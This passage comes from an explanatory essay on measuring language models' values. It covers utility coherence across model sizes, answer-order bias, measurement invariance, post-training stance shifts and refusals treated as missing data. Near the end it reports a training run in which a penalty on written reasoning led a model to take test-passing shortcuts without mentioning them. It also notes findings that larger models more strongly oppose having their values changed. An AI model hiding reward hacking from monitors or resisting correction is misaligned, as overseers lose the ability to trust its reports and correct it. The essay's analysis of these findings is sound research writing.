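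Song and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each with one version from before instruction tuning, a form of post-training, and one from after. On the original value items, the intended value explained an average of 42% of the variation before tuning and 61% after. On the rewritten items, it explained about 45% both times. Some of the structure was therefore present before instruction tuning. Tuning seems to have strengthened it mainly where an item's subject was obvious, but four pairs are too few to be sure.

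Two checkpoints can therefore pass a configural test simply because both have learned which values go together. Their personas can then produce the same factors, even if neither checkpoint's own replies reflect those values.

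## Can value scores be compared between models and across model sizes?

A model's tendency to agree with everything can skew its ratings. A forced choice between two outcomes avoids this problem, and the best-known claim about values and model size is based on such choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models' preferences become more coherent and more alike as models get larger.

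### Preferences and model size

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually repeated each question ten times, and they also swapped the two options. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that expresses how strongly the model prefers it. In their model, the probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

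P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² is its variance. Adding the same number to every μ changes none of the probabilities, and neither does doubling every μ and σ. Like the latent variable in a factor model, utilities have no natural zero or unit, so a utility of 2 in one model can't be compared directly with a utility of 2 in another.

The main measure of capability was the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Models with higher scores made more decisive choices, and their fitted utilities predicted new choices better. The probability of a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models. The utilities of high-scoring models also resembled one another more closely.

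Mazeika and colleagues calculated coherence separately for each model, so comparing it requires no common zero or unit, but it does require that choices reflect preferences to the same degree in every model. Suppose a model is biased towards whichever option is labelled A. Let d be the difference in utility between x and y, divided by its noise, and let b be the strength of the bias. The model chooses x with probability Φ(d + b) when x is option A and Φ(d − b) when it is option B. Take three outcomes spaced so that d is 1 between neighbours. Without the bias, the model picks the better of two neighbouring outcomes 84% of the time, and three sampled preferences form a cycle 4% of the time. When b is 2, these figures, averaged over both orders, become 58% and 22%, although the utilities are the same. Random choices would give 50% and 25%.

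Mazeika and colleagues report that such order effects become rarer as models grow, and this decline could explain part of the rise in coherence. They interpret the effects as a way of expressing indifference when the format has no option for it. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever was listed as option A. It chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. But a simple bias towards option A would produce the same pattern, because it would decide the choice only when the two options are close in value.

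The measure of capability has the same weakness, since MMLU also uses lettered options. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which averaging over rotated options raised MMLU accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. A preference for one letter can therefore lower a model's measured capability and coherence together. It is unclear how much this matters. Meyer and colleagues found only a weak link between model size and response bias in personality ratings.

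The finding that utilities converge has a related problem. Mazeika and colleagues compared models by cosine similarity, which ignores the unit and, if the utilities are centred, the zero point as well. Noise still affects it. If the true utilities of two models correlate at r, and the reliabilities of the estimates are R₁ and R₂, the expected correlation between the estimates is

r × √(R₁R₂)

Suppose the true correlation between any two models' utilities is 0.9. Two small models with reliabilities of 0.5 would appear to correlate at 0.45, and two large models with reliabilities of 0.95 would appear to correlate at 0.86. Utilities would seem to converge as models get larger, even though every pair is equally similar. Researchers could check for this by fitting each model's utilities twice, from separate sets of choices, to estimate reliability, and then correcting the correlations for it.

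Some of the claims about particular values are also based on correlations. For example, Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models are more opposed to having their values changed and to outcomes that give an AI coercive power. Noise would pull both correlations towards zero in small models. But if noise were the main reason for these trends, the correlation between utilities and non-coercive power should also have grown with model size, and it was moderately high at every size.

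In another well-known result, GPT-4o's utilities implied an exchange rate of roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Such exchange rates should be easier to compare between models than the utilities themselves, because outcomes with equal utility stay equal when the scale's unit or zero point changes.

But the underlying choices depend on the answer format. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from pairs of countries, drawn from a set of 11. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair. Khan and colleagues averaged these ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so they did not test the ten-to-one figure. Still, a preference that strong should remain when a neutral option is added, unless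 the model has learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer. Mazeika and colleagues suspect something like this, noting that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

### Does coherence still rise with size in later tests?

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences are coherent. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of that outcome. They rewrote 100 of the statements from *Utility Engineering* in seven versions each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed statements. A set of seven comparisons passed if a better version never won less often than a worse one. The table shows the share that passed for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

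| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle size did best in both columns, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest one without it. Comparing a small model that answers immediately with a large one that reasons first could therefore make an effect of reasoning look like an effect of size.

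The pass rate is an imperfect measure of coherence. Ajayi and colleagues present each comparison in both orders, so a model that always picks option A produces a win rate of exactly half at every step, and this flat line passes. A model with sensible preferences can fail because of one stray answer among the 20 at a single step. Ajayi and colleagues add measures of the overall trend to deal with this.

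Models are much more consistent when only a number changes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to outcomes such as saving different numbers of animals. Within each species, religion or country, the rank correlation between the number saved and the utility averaged 0.9998. Consistency about quantities therefore doesn't guarantee consistency about differences in kind. Stated preferences also don't necessarily guide behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites an attempt to use models' preferences as incentives for better work, which had no reliable effect.

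Preferences also depend on the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) gave five models choices between 50 outcomes, either as a plain question or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts (the average rank correlation was 0.96), partly because the list included outcomes as different as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease. But on average, 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, but in none of them when asked the plain question.

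Trhlik and colleagues call Claude the most context-sensitive of the five models and Llama-8B the least. Claude did have a larger share of statistically significant rank changes, 33% compared with 12% for Llama, but the average change was about the same size, 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. More of Claude's changes were significant probably because its choices were less noisy, which made a shift of a given size easier to detect.

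A different measure does support the larger effect for Claude. Trhlik and colleagues compared the ratio of two outcomes' utilities across contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 3.68 times the smallest in Claude and 1.69 times in Llama. However, these ratios depend on the zero point, which the researchers set at the outcome "no change". Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 1. If "no change" becomes more attractive by 0.5, the utilities fall to 1.5 and 0.5, and their ratio rises from 2 to 3 although the gap between them is unchanged. Noise alone would also make the largest of five ratios exceed the smallest.

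### What a position on the map assumes

Placing a model on the Inglehart–Welzel map requires even more comparability, because it treats the model as if it were a country. With the weights that Nguyen and Ahmad derived from country averages, a model's horizontal position is

position = 1.81 × Σ w_j (a_j − m_j)/s_j + 0.38

Here a_j is the model's answer to question j, and m_j and s_j are the mean and standard deviation of the country averages for that question. The weight w_j reflects how those country averages vary with the averages for the other questions.

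Using these weights for a model assumes configural, metric and scalar invariance between models and countries, but value indices from the same survey often fail tests of this invariance even when only countries are compared. Only ten models answered enough questions to have a position, which is too few to run the tests properly for models.

Comparing one respondent with a national average creates a further difficulty. Suppose that, in the average country, 25% of people say that most people can be trusted, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between countries, and that the question has a weight of 0.3. A model that always says yes is then five standard deviations above the mean, which puts it 2.7 map units to the right of where an average answer would. If a change of prompt makes it always say no, it moves to 0.9 units left of that point. This one changed answer moves the model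 3.6 units, which would happen to a country only if nearly all its people changed their minds. This helps explain how Nguyen and Ahmad could move a model by 2.4 units just by changing the prompt's tone.

Their noise-to-signal ratio shows whether the differences between models are large enough to detect:

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

For each question, σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers over ten repeats, σ_prompt is the standard deviation over 30 wordings, and σ_culture is the spread of the average answers across the 12 models. In the 49 noisy combinations mentioned earlier, the sum of σ_seed and σ_prompt is greater than σ_culture. This count is somewhat too high, because independent sources of noise partly cancel out. For example, if σ_culture is 1 and both noise terms are 0.6, their sum is 1.2, but they should be combined as √(0.6² + 0.6²), or 0.85, which is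 below the spread. However, Nguyen and Ahmad probably underestimated the sampling noise of the commercial models, since they could not fully control the models' randomness, and this would make the count too low.

The ratio also depends on which models are in the study. Adding a model with extreme answers would raise σ_culture and lower the other models' ratios, without making any answer more reliable. A low median ratio for a question can also hide an unstable model. The question on homosexuality had a median ratio of only 0.57, partly because four models always gave the maximum rating, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer in 25 of the 29 other wordings.

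The next table shows the positions of models of different sizes from two families, with each model's median ratio over the ten questions.

| | Self-expression | Secular-rational | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 1.54 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 1.14 |

GPT-4o was much noisier than GPT-4o-mini, so reliability does not simply improve with size. The clearest difference is between the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen, which are 4.56 units apart on the secular-rational axis. Both have low ratios, so noise is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap still does not establish that the larger version is more traditional, because a small model can misread an answer scale the same way every time, as Qwen did with reverse-coded questions in Wang's experiment.

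Models also differ in which questions they refuse to answer. Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every prompt, so it has no position on the map. Wightman and colleagues found refusal rates between 0.8% for Mistral Large and 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 on questions from the European Social Survey. When they dropped the eight questions that some models would not answer, agreement with human respondents fell from 0.614 to 0.584 for one version of Mistral Medium but only from 0.746 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7, which widened the gap between the two models from 0.132 to 0.161. Restricting the comparison to shared questions is reasonable, but the values compared then depend partly on what the most cautious model refuses to answer.

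### Ranks and levels

A model's value scores can change with the format of the questions. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions, reversed the order of the answer options, and asked for either the number or the full text of an answer. These changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data. The models also compared pairs of job applications that differed in cultural style, such as individualist or collectivist. Changing the number of points on the rating scale significantly affected the results for five of the six cultural dimensions. The order of the models might still hold, because if a format moves every model's score by the same amount, the differences between models stay the same.

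GYROval, the benchmark by Didenko and colleagues, tests this idea. It has 224 short scenarios, one for every combination of seven themes, four roles and eight aspects of the two Inglehart–Welzel axes. In each scenario, the model chooses between two defensible actions. Its score on an axis is the share of choices that favour the emancipative or the secular side. Twenty models answered in English. Didenko and colleagues ranked them separately under each condition and measured the agreement with Kendall's W:

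W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here n is the number of models and m is the number of conditions. S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total over the conditions and the average rank total. The published figures include a correction for ties. W is 1 if every condition ranks the models in the same order, and it averages 1/m if the orders are random.

| What varied | Conditions | W, emancipative | W, secular | Average by chance |
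|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.740 | 0.510 | 0.25 |
| Theme | 7 | 0.651 | 0.497 | 0.14 |
| Language | 2 | 0.951 | 0.895 | 0.50 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.50 |

All of these values are higher than chance would produce, but not all show strong agreement. For roles on the secular axis, 0.510 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.35 between pairs of rankings. The order was steadier at the top and bottom than in the middle, where T-Lite ranked anywhere from 4th to 19th on the emancipative axis, depending on the role.

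Meanwhile, the levels varied a great deal. Averaged over all the models, the share of emancipative or secular choices was 0.797 when they judged someone else's behaviour and 0.573 when they acted as an agent, a difference of 0.224. The spread across themes was 0.207. The effect of role also differed between models. On the emancipative axis, DeepSeek V3.2 varied by 0.071 between roles and GigaChat 2 Max by 0.461. Didenko and colleagues explicitly reject measurement invariance across these conditions and claim only that the broad order is stable.

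Eleven of the models also answered a Russian translation of the same scenarios, and language affected their scores far less than role did. Ten gave more emancipative answers in Russian and seven gave more secular ones, but the average absolute shifts were only 0.029 and 0.036. Two of the 22 comparisons were statistically significant when Didenko and colleagues treated each scenario as one observation, and neither remained so after they corrected for the number of tests. The rank correlations between the two languages were 0.90 and 0.79.

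Stable ranks would not establish invariance even if W were 1. Didenko and colleagues presented the two options in a fixed order. They could classify 141 items by which option was the emancipative or secular one, and it came second in 129 of them. Suppose two models would both choose the emancipative option 60% of the time, but one of them picks the second option regardless of content on 30% of the items. Its expected score is

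0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × (129/141) = 0.69

This model outranks the other by nine points in every role and theme, and very likely in Russian too. Its bias is the same everywhere, which makes the ranking more stable. The second options were also longer on average and contained more hedging, so a model that prefers cautious wording would gain in the same way. Didenko and colleagues mention a pilot study that found no substantial order effects, but they no longer have its sample size or effect sizes. They plan to repeat part of the benchmark with the options in both orders, which would show how much of the ranking depends on their order.

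W also depends on which models a study includes. Trhlik and colleagues found an average W of 0.66 for emotions and personality traits in models' writing, and concluded that the rankings depend on context. Didenko and colleagues found similar W values for roles, but concluded that the order is largely stable. The models in the first study typically scored within 0.3 percentage points of one another, so tiny changes could reorder them, whereas scores in the second study, GYROval, ranged over 28.8 points. Adding a few extreme models will raise W without making the questions more comparable.

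Ranks also help little with many claims about change. If every model became more secular by the same amount, neither the order nor W would change.

### Desirable answers and test recognition

Some biases may grow with capability, which would make them easy to mistake for an effect of size on values. In 2024, Aadesh Salecha and colleagues varied how many Big Five questions a model saw at once. With more questions, the answers moved towards the socially desirable end of each trait, such as lower neuroticism. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations, and the effect seemed larger in newer models. Reversing the meaning of the questions reduced the shift but didn't eliminate it, so a tendency to agree explained only part of it. Salecha and colleagues concluded that the models could infer from the questions that someone was evaluating their personality. Social desirability also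 helped explain the main component in Plisiecki and colleagues' later study of 50 models.

Suppose a small and a large model both score 4.0 on benevolence when they don't recognise a values test, and both rate the items 0.8 points higher when they do. If the small model recognises the test in a quarter of its runs and the large one in three quarters, their average scores are 4.2 and 4.6, and a study would report that benevolence rises with size. Centring would not remove the difference, because a model giving socially desirable answers does not raise all its ratings equally. It would probably lower its ratings for power, which would make the centred gap larger. The scalar test would not detect the difference if the rise in each item were proportional to its loading.

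A researcher can repeat Salecha and colleagues' experiment on the models being compared, asking the items one at a time and then all together. If the gap between two models is wider when the items are asked together, a plausible cause is that the models recognize the test. A gap that stays the same is harder to interpret, because the models Song and colleagues tested could often identify the value behind a single item.

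## When fine-tuning changes a value score, have the values changed?

Two checkpoints of one model have the same size and design and most of the same training, so fewer differences could distort a comparison between them than between two separate models. But fine-tuning can change how a model answers as well as what it favours. Management researchers had a similar problem in the 1970s when measuring whether workplace programmes had changed employees' attitudes.

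### Real change, recalibration and redefinition

In 1976, Robert Golembiewski, Keith Billingsley and Samuel Yeager distinguished three kinds of change, which they called alpha, beta and gamma. Suppose employees rate their team's cooperation from 1 to 7 before and after a course on teamwork. If the average rises because people cooperate more, that is real change (alpha). If the course shows employees what excellent cooperation looks like, they might judge their team more strictly and rate it lower even though the team hasn't changed, which is recalibration (beta). And if they used to think cooperation meant avoiding arguments and now think it means sharing information, they have redefined the concept (gamma), so the two ratings measure different things.

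One way to detect recalibration is to ask people, after the course, to rate again how things were before it. James Terborg, George Howard and Scott Maxwell proposed a technique of this kind. In *On the Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, Terborg (1982) compares it with a rival technique, which he warns can cause serious problems of interpretation. A language model can't remember how it was before fine-tuning, but a developer who has kept the earlier checkpoint can run that checkpoint again.

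Another way is factor analysis, which Neal Schmitt (1982) applied to a questionnaire about human needs that people had answered before and after employment. He also altered the data to imitate recalibration, and the analysis detected the change.

Health researchers call this problem response shift. A patient who can do much less after a serious illness may still rate her quality of life as 7 out of 10, as she did before, because she now compares herself with other patients. In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz described three sources of response shift: recalibration, redefinition and a change in priorities, such as when family becomes more important to a patient's quality of life and work becomes less important. In 2005, Frans Oort matched each source to a part of the factor model. The table applies his scheme to a benevolence test.

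| Kind of change | What changes in the factor model | Example after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Real change | Latent mean | The model favours helping others more |
| Recalibration | Intercepts | The model gives higher ratings at the same level of benevolence |
| Changed priorities | Sizes of the loadings | Helping when asked becomes a stronger sign of benevolence, and loyalty to friends a weaker one |
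| Redefinition | Which items reflect which latent variable | The items about helping move with the conformity items |

(Oort also treats a change in the error variances as a form of recalibration.)

Several of these changes can happen together. When the same items still reflect benevolence, the change in item j's average rating between checkpoints 1 and 2 has three parts:

change = (τ_j2 − τ_j1) + λ_j1(κ_2 − κ_1) + (λ_j2 − λ_j1)κ_2

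The change in an item's average score has three parts. The first is the change in the intercept, the second is the real change in benevolence, measured with the original loading, and the third comes from the change in the loading. For example, an item's average might rise from 3.8 to 4.4 because its intercept rose by 0.3, the latent mean rose from 0 to 0.25, and the loading rose from 0.8 to 1.2. The three parts are then 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so only a third of the rise is real change on the original scale.

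A researcher needs anchor items to calculate this. The result can still be distorted if the intercepts drift in proportion to the loadings, or if ratings are near the end of the scale. Ignoring the problem is worse, though. Edwards, Houts and Wirth (2017), in *Measurement invariance, the lack thereof, and modeling change*, use simulated data to show that wrongly assuming invariance can distort both scores and the conclusions drawn from them. One of their examples concerns change over time.

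A doctor who wants to know whether a treatment worked may regard a patient's new priorities as a nuisance, but a study of values is meant to measure priorities. If fine-tuning made obedience to the user central to a model's benevolence, developers would probably care more about that than about a rise of 0.2 in the average score.

### Stances during post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how models' opinions change during post-training. They started with four base models, which have only been pre-trained: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each on one of two public datasets of example replies. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers that an earlier OpenAI model wrote.

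Bhatia and colleagues saved checkpoints at regular intervals and gave each one 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. Each checkpoint generated five free-form answers to every question. GPT-4o then labelled each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral, and gave a probability for each label. The researchers define a model's value on a topic as the average of these probabilities. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 92%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers.

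The stances changed early in fine-tuning. When Llama 3B was fine-tuned on WildChat, the probability of a neutral reply about immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, the probability of a neutral reply hardly changed (0.01), but that of a supportive reply rose by 0.15. The training data differed in a similar way. Of the conversations related to the test topics, GPT-4o classified 72.3% in WildChat as neutral and 67% in Alpaca as supportive.

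Bhatia and colleagues then used preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better. They tested three algorithms (PPO, DPO and SimPO) on two popular datasets. They describe the resulting changes as minimal or absent, but some of the changes they report for one dataset, UltraFeedback, are larger. SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 and support for immigration by 0.18, which is more than the 0.15 from fine-tuning on Alpaca.

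They suspected that most changes were small because the better and worse replies in these datasets usually take the same stance. To check, they generated opposing replies to 9,453 prompts. DPO raised Llama 3B's support for immigration by 0.53 when the reply in favour was marked as better, and raised its opposition by 0.46 when the reply against was. PPO had almost no effect on support in either case, probably because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

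Almost all of the change under DPO came from neutral replies, which fell by 0.51 in one case and 0.40 in the other. When DPO trained the model to oppose immigration, support fell by only 0.06. On average, then, DPO mainly replaced neutral replies with ones that took a side, and did little to turn support into opposition.

The method rules out one kind of recalibration, a new habit of answering 5 instead of 4, as an explanation for the shifts, because the models never use a rating scale and GPT-4o applies the same categories at every checkpoint. But a model may also become more or less willing to express a view. GPT-4o's neutral category includes both balanced replies and replies that avoid taking a stance. Of 500 neutral WildChat conversations the researchers examined, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced. A model that learns to refuse from such examples will appear more neutral, whatever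 it would otherwise have said.

The method can't rule out redefinition either, because it averages over 50 questions per topic. A model could become more welcoming to refugees and stricter about border controls while its average stance on immigration stayed the same. None of this contradicts Bhatia and colleagues' claim that post-training changes the values a model expresses. By their definition, a shift towards neutrality is a change in values even if refusals caused it.

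### Training on a known mixture of opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, also began with base models but decided not to score them. Given multiple-choice questions, the base models picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time because they had not yet learned to answer with an option number. Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning would have shown a large shift, much of it due to learning the answer format.

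Instead, they compared checkpoints that had learned the same format from different opinions. They took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed, and wrote 25 paraphrases of some of them. From these they built 11 training sets, in which the share of answers from the first group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They used three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and five training paths. Every path started with supervised fine-tuning. One stopped there, and the others added DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement learning method), or both in either order.

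Their agreement score is

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first and second group's majority answer. A score of 0.5 means that it sides with both groups equally often.

On questions that the training covered, all five paths exaggerated the imbalance. For example, when 70% of the training answers came from one group, a model would agree with that group more than 70% of the time. The scoring could produce this by itself, because it counts only the most probable option. A model that gave the first group's answer a probability of 0.7 on every question would get an agreement score of 1. But the exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues calculated agreement from all the probabilities. It was weakest when GRPO came last, and strongest after supervised fine-tuning alone or when DPO came last.

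Agreement followed the training mixture much more closely when models reasoned before answering. A checkpoint that reasons first could therefore score differently from one that answers directly, even if both learned from the same mixture of opinions.

This study provides better evidence against recalibration than a before-and-after comparison. The checkpoints had learned different opinions, and a habit of choosing the first option would not make agreement follow those opinions. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama's agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 across the 11 training sets.

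It is less clear how general the change was. On questions that the training did not cover, agreement moved in the same direction but less far, and it levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers. If only a general political leaning had changed, and both sets of questions reflected it equally well, agreement should have moved equally on both sets. Suppose agreement rises from 0.5 to 0.95 on covered questions and from 0.5 to 0.7 on the rest. About 0.2 of the rise on covered questions could then be a general change, while the other 0.25 is specific to those questions. In the factor model, the specific part is a change in their intercepts.

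A further experiment suggests that part of the change went beyond a habit of answering survey questions in a certain way. Liu and colleagues had checkpoints with opposite leanings answer questions from three ordinary tests, including school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of their teacher checkpoint's leaning, even on survey questions that the teacher's training had not covered. This happened in every combination of training path, test and smaller model.

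Checkpoints with similar scores could still differ greatly. The researchers told Llama checkpoints to ignore earlier instructions and choose the answer of the group they usually disagreed with. They also tried reducing the changes the last stage of training had made to the network. The table shows how often checkpoints that had ended up siding with Democrats switched to the Republican answer, after two stages of training.

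| Leaning after the first stage | Told to choose the other answer | Last stage reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

All of these checkpoints had agreement scores above 0.6, but the scores were not identical, which may explain some of the differences. Still, the checkpoints that had started out Republican were the hardest to sway with an instruction and by far the easiest to change back by weakening the last stage. Liu and colleagues conclude that you can't tell how stable a preference is from the agreement score alone. An average over many questions also can't exclude redefinition, and they don't claim that it can. Checking whether the answers are organised differently as well would require a factor analysis. Liu and colleagues also caution against treating the preferences as equivalent to social bias, because scores on tests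 of social bias did not consistently follow them.

### Refusals as missing answers

Fine-tuning often changes how many questions a model declines to answer. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) separated this effect from the opinions themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model on left-wing and right-wing American views, giving six models including the two originals. Each model wrote 105 free-text responses to each of 105 political statements. Another language model rated each response on a four-level agreement scale or marked it as "prefer not to answer".

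The researchers then used item response theory in two stages. The first stage models refusals with the standard curve

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_j(θ − β_j)))

where θ is the tendency to refuse, and β_j and α_j are the difficulty and discrimination of statement j (the position and steepness of its curve). The second stage uses only the replies that took a position. It estimates a separate θ, which runs from left to right.

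The original GPT-3.5 refused 92.55% of the time, the left-wing version 0.42% and the right-wing version 1.66%. In a typical run, the original took a position on about eight of the 105 statements, while the fine-tuned versions did so on almost all of them. Comparing their average opinions would therefore mostly mean comparing answers to different statements.

The average of the answers a model gives can rise or fall when its refusals change, even if its opinions don't. Let x_j be the rating the model would give item j if it answered, and r_j the probability that it answers. Then

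average of answered items = x̄ + cov(r, x) / r̄

where x̄ is the average over all the items, r̄ is the average probability of answering, and cov(r, x) is positive if the model is more likely to answer items that it rates highly.

Suppose a checkpoint rates five statements in favour of personal freedom 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, so its average score is 4. Fine-tuning then teaches it to refuse to rate the last two, about abortion and assisted dying, because they are controversial. The remaining three average 5, so the score rises by 1. The formula gives the same result, since r̄ and the covariance are both 0.6. A researcher might report that the model had become more liberal, although none of its opinions had changed.

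In this example, comparing only the three statements that both checkpoints answer would solve the problem, since their average is 5 both times. It would not help if a model refused a single item more often when it would have given a particular answer. Suppose a checkpoint plays many personas, half of whom would rate abortion 6 and the other half 2. After fine-tuning, it refuses 80% of the time when it would have answered 2. The item's average rises from 4 to (0.5 × 6 + 0.1 × 2)/0.6 = 5.33, but the comparison still includes the item because both checkpoints answer it at least some of the time. The missing answers also reduce the variation between personas, which can change the loadings.

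A researcher who doesn't know why a model refuses can still calculate how much the missing answers could change the average. If agreement is coded from 1 to 4, each missing answer could have been any value in that range. With a refusal rate of m, the highest and lowest possible averages over all replies are therefore 3m apart. The table applies this to the refusal rates that Wachter and colleagues report.

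| Model | Refusal rate | Gap between highest and lowest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original | 92.55% | 2.78 |
| GPT-3.5, left-wing | 0.42% | 0.01 |
| GPT-3.5, right-wing | 1.66% | 0.05 |
| Llama, original | 55.02% | 1.65 |
| Llama, left-wing | 3.54% | 0.11 |
| Llama, right-wing | 12.56% | 0.38 |

The scale is only 3 points long, so the original GPT-3.5's answers hardly limit what its average could have been. This calculation assumes an opinion behind each refusal, which may be false for a language model. If there isn't one, the refusal is part of how the model behaves, and the researcher should report it separately.

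Wachter and colleagues found that both original models scored between their left-wing and right-wing versions. They conclude that such models mostly avoid taking political positions and are less biased than earlier studies suggested. The refusal rates support the claim about avoidance but are weaker evidence about bias, because a model can lean to one side on the questions it refuses. The second stage has no answers to those questions, so its estimates are sound only if refusals don't depend on the opinion withheld, once the model's other answers are taken into account.

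The two-stage method avoids mistaking a change in the refusal rate for a change in ideology, but it does not test for recalibration or redefinition. Wachter and colleagues fitted the same item parameters to all six models, so they assumed that each statement works the same way before and after fine-tuning.

Whether a study finds a shift can depend on how it scores refusals. For example, a model might support immigration in 40% of its replies, oppose it in 30% and be neutral in 30%. If fine-tuning makes the model refuse half of the time, whatever it would have said, 20% of its replies will support immigration and 15% will oppose it. If a study counts refusals as neutral, as Bhatia and colleagues do, neutrality rises from 30% to 65% and support halves. Among replies that take a side, however, 57% are supportive both before and after fine-tuning. Both results are correct, but only the second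 suggests that the model's leaning stayed the same, and it does so only because the refusals in this example are unrelated to the model's opinions.

### When training acts on the indicator

A refusal leaves a visible gap in the data, but training can also weaken the link between an indicator and the behaviour it is supposed to reveal while the data still look complete. Google described a case of this in October 2026 in its published safety work on the Gemini 4 Argon model.

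Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour, including shortcuts such as code that passes a test without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's approach to such risks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the report's main figures on this case in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

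During training, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have wrongly thought that the model was behaving much better. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

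If the signs in the solutions measure shortcuts accurately, talk per shortcut fell to 0.39/1.26, or about 31%, of its original level. In the factor model, with the tendency to take shortcuts as the latent variable, this resembles a loading shrinking by more than two thirds. The signs in the solutions are also an indirect measure, so the true figure could differ.

Google could detect the problem because it had a second measure that the penalty on the reasoning did not act on directly. A value questionnaire is open to the same problem if developers train a model on its items or close paraphrases. The scores may then improve much more than the model's behaviour, just as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, agreement rose more on the practised questions than on the others. A researcher with only the questionnaire scores could not tell this from a real change in values.

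## Do value scores keep their meaning when the language of the prompt changes?

Unlike fine-tuning, switching the prompt from English to Spanish doesn't change the model's network. If the scores change, the cause must be the translated questions or the way the model responds to the new language.

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on Schwartz's security items in English and 4.8 in Spanish. Translation may have changed the meaning of an item. The Spanish word *seguridad* covers both "safety" and "security", so an item about personal safety may become partly an item about policing and borders. The model may also use the answer scale differently in Spanish, choosing "very much like me" more readily whatever the portrait describes. Or it may express different values in Spanish, perhaps because the Spanish texts it learned from emphasize security more. Only this last explanation involves a true difference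 in the latent mean.

In most surveys of people, different respondents answer each language version, so a difference between Danes and Spaniards could come from the people or from the wording of the questions. Bilingual people can answer both versions, but they are not typical of either country and may remember their earlier answers. A language model can answer every version, and it won't remember its earlier answers if each question starts a new conversation. A researcher can also give it two Spanish translations to see how much its answers depend on the translator.

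But if a model really expresses different values in Spanish, its answers in the two languages reflect different levels of the value "security", as if two people had given them.

### Five models on the Political Compass

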